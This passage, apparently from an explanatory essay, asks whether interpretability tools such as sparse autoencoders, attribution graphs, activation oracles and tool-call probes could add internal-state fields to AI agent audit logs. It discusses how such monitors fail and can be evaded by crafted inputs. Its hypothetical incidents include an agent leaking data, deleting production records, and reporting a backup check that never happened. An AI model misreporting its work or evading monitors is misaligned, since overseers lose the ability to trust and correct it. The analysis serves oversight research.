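*h* ≈ *z*₁*e*₁ + *z*₂*e*₂ + *z*₃*e*₃ + …

Each *e* is a direction, or feature, and each *z* is its strength, which is never negative and usually zero. In the earlier superposition example, a French text about a database produced the stream (0.5, 0.87), which is hard to read. An autoencoder with the right three directions could rewrite it as 1 × database + 1 × French. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the original numbers accurately from few features. One common design keeps only the strongest features, for example 64 out of 16,384. Logging 64 features would take about 240 bytes per token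 for each layer, including two bytes for each strength.

After a feature is found, a language model typically names it by reading passages where the feature is active and writing a description. Researchers test the description by measuring how well a model can use it to tell passages where the feature is active from passages where it isn't. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an average score of 0.72 on this test, with a quarter of the descriptions scoring below 0.62. Guessing would score about 0.5, since the test used equal numbers of both kinds of passage. A log that presented these descriptions as facts would therefore contain many poor ones.

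Rewriting activations as features also loses information. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024, captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations of one layer. The same year, OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, and GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The lost information was therefore important to the model's predictions. A log entry should at least include how much was lost for that token, because the cause of an action could lie in the missing part.

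### Features that change between training runs

A log needs a stable vocabulary, but the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on the random numbers that set its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only those numbers. They paired up the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if the two features pointed in nearly the same direction. Only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and 42% of about 33,000 were shared for a much smaller model. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a given run had no counterpart in any of the others.

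The differences between runs affect how features are described. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The nearest match in the other run was a feature for single characters inside longer words, with a score of 0.56. A log based on the second autoencoder might have no entries for court citations, even though the model processed the same text in the same way.

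An operator can solve part of this problem by freezing one autoencoder and recording its version with every entry, so that feature 4,012 means the same thing in every entry made with that version. But the autoencoder has to be replaced when the model changes, and old and new entries may not be comparable. A feature's absence from an entry is also weak evidence that the model did not represent the concept, because the autoencoder may have no feature for it.

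Later work suggests that the features shared across runs matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never reappeared. Removing stable features made the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable ones had little effect. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details, such as fragments of words. Together they covered much the same region of the activations in every run, but each run divided that region differently.

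An operator could therefore build a dictionary only from stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues did this by pooling features from several runs, and the resulting autoencoder worked almost as well as an ordinary one. Their main results come from a small model, though, and Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between runs as dictionaries grew. Stability also doesn't guarantee that a feature's name is correct. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who got plausible descriptions even for features of untrained networks with random weights.

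### From a prompt to an attribution graph

A list of active features still doesn't show how the model got from its input to its output. An attribution graph tries to add the links. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin", the method works as follows:

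1. **Build a readable substitute.** Before looking at any prompt, the researchers train a "replacement model", which imitates the network's neurons with 30 million features. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, describes how.
2. **Run the prompt.** They record which features are active. The substitute copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, and "error nodes" fill in whatever the features fail to reproduce. Nobody can interpret the error nodes.
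3. **Calculate the links.** The graph connects each feature to the later features, and finally to the output, that it affected.
4. **Prune it.** The software removes features and links that contributed little.
5. **Group the features.** People read examples of text for the remaining features and combine related ones, such as several that concern Texas.
6. **Test the result.** The researchers suppress or replace a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

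The graph showed "Dallas" leading to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Such an entry would be far more useful than a probe's score because it proposes a chain of causes and includes an experiment that tests it.

But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic said when it announced the research that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. An agent's run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so nobody could produce such an entry for every step. An investigator might do it for one decisive token, such as the first part of the stranger's email address.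 If that graph were unreadable, the investigator couldn't move on to another example as a researcher can, because they have to explain that particular incident.

A graph can also predict the output correctly but misrepresent the steps that led to it. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong report on a one-week research project, tested Lindsey and colleagues' type of substitute on a tiny network whose workings were known. The substitute represented a chain of several steps as a sum of direct links, and the usual training pressure to use few features encouraged this. For the leaked price list, such a graph might link document 17 directly to the email and omit the intermediate step in which the model misclassified the stranger as a customer. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but it is a reason to test a graph's links as well as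 its final prediction.

### Asking a model to describe the activations

Some methods have a language model describe the activations in ordinary sentences instead of using a dictionary. Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues presented in 2024, copies activations from one run into a second run, where the model is prompted to describe them. Other researchers train a model to answer questions about activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that such models, which they call activation oracles, could uncover facts that a network had learned in training and that were not in its input.

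An entry could then read "The model takes the recipient for an existing customer", and an investigator could ask follow-up questions about the same activations. Each answer requires running a language model, so it takes much more computation than a probe. A larger problem is that a fluent answer may come from the describing model's own knowledge rather than from the activations. Millicent Li and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pass some common tests of these methods without access to the activations. For example, if the describing model knows that the agent was writing to a customer's address, it can guess that the agent takes the recipient for an existing customer.

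One can test a description by asking the describing model the same question about activations from an unrelated run. If the answer stays the same, it didn't come from the activations. Without such checks, these descriptions have the same weakness as a chain of thought, which is that they may not reflect what the model actually computed.

### The decision to make a tool call

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct link so far between an internal state and an entry in an action log. The paper studies Qwen3-8B, an open model that begins every tool call with the same special token. When the model answers without writing out its reasoning first, its first token therefore shows whether it has decided to call a tool.

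The researchers wrote pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs in which changing the verb had this effect. For each pair, they took the layer 24 activations at the last position before the reply and subtracted those for the text-reply request from those for the tool-call request. Averaging the differences over 300 pairs gave them a single direction in the residual stream.

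On 200 new pairs, adding this direction made the model call a tool in every "discuss" case, and subtracting it stopped the call in every "write" case. The direction also worked for web searches, database queries and emails after the researchers adjusted its strength. A random direction of the same strength changed none of those decisions.

In realistic conversations with a long history and 16 to 43 tools, the direction gave weaker control. Adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, but subtracting it prevented only 36.7% of calls, so other parts of the computation must also be able to produce a call. Gong and colleagues found a similar direction in all seven models they tested, though it transferred to new situations less well in some than in others.

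They also traced where the decision came from. The scaffold's instructions for formatting a tool call gave the model a strong tendency to make one. With the full scaffold, the probability of a call was about 0.85 for a neutrally worded request but 0.004 for a request to analyse something. Features signalling that no tool is needed accounted for much of this reduction. When the researchers switched off the five features with the largest effect, the model called a tool in 25.5% of the "discuss" cases.

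An operator could log the strength of this direction next to every tool call. For most calls it would add little, because the trail already records that the call took place. The value doesn't indicate which tool the model chose or with what arguments, so it wouldn't explain why "orders" disappeared from production. It might be more useful where a call is missing, such as when an agent reports that it checked a backup but the log contains no such check. A high value would suggest that the model came close to making the call, and a low value would suggest that it never began to. Gong and colleagues tested the direction by changing it, not by using it as a monitor, so someone would first have to measure how reliably it distinguishes such cases.

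### Networks with boundaries built in

All these methods look for readable states in a network that training had no reason to make readable. Some researchers change the network instead.

A network with a concept bottleneck has to estimate certain properties before it answers. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built one for knee X-rays in 2020. It first estimates features that doctors use, such as bone spurs, and then grades the arthritis from those estimates alone. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network. A log of the estimates would be short, and a doctor could correct an estimate and see whether the grade changed.

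The estimates are less reliable than they look, because a network can pass extra information through their exact values, as Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021. The difference between 0.73 and 0.74 for "bone spur" may encode something unrelated to bone spurs. Limiting each estimate to yes or no would leave less room for this, but it would also discard information that the network could use. Somebody also has to list the concepts in advance, which is feasible for assessing knees but hard for an agent that may have to do tasks as different as booking flights and repairing software.

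Codebook features, which Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman introduced in 2023, make a network replace its activations at chosen points with the sum of a few vectors from a fixed codebook. The method doesn't require a list of concepts. Recording eight codes out of 10,000 takes 14 bits per code, or 14 bytes in total. If later layers receive information only through the codes, a log of them captures everything passed on, unlike the output of a sparse autoencoder. Performance fell modestly, but the networks were small by current standards. People still have to work out what each code means.

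In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close quoted text in a program, they could isolate circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Some were small enough for a person to follow step by step. However, such a model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one with the same ability. Companies are therefore unlikely to build general-purpose agents this way, though a small readable model might be practical for a narrow job such as approving payments.

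### Whether to put these fields in a trail

Internal fields are most worth adding where the other records show little. An action log can't show that a model recognised a request as an attack before it complied, and models like GPT-6 Astra write down less of their reasoning than their predecessors did. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every token, and an investigator can use even an unreliable score to decide which of a thousand steps to read first.

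A labelled field looks more certain than it is. If the entry for the leaked price list contains "deception: 0.02", a manager or a judge may read it as a finding that the model was honest. But the probe may have been trained on short examples, or its score may track the model's own decisions. Sealing the entry would make the number look more trustworthy without making it more accurate. Attackers can also craft inputs that make a model misbehave while its activations look harmless to this kind of monitor, as Luke Bailey and colleagues have shown.

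The objection seems to rule out treating such fields as conclusive evidence, especially to clear a model of blame. It has less force against using them as leads if each entry includes the exact probe or dictionary, the threshold, and the false-alarm and miss rates on data that resemble the agent's real work. An investigator can then test a lead with reruns.

An operator that runs an open model can also postpone much of this work. If it keeps the complete text and the exact weights, an auditor can later apply a probe that didn't exist at the time of the incident. A customer of a closed model would need the provider to calculate the scores and include them with each reply. Unless an independent auditor has access to the weights, the customer would be relying on scores that only the provider can compute, and the provider has an interest in defending its model.
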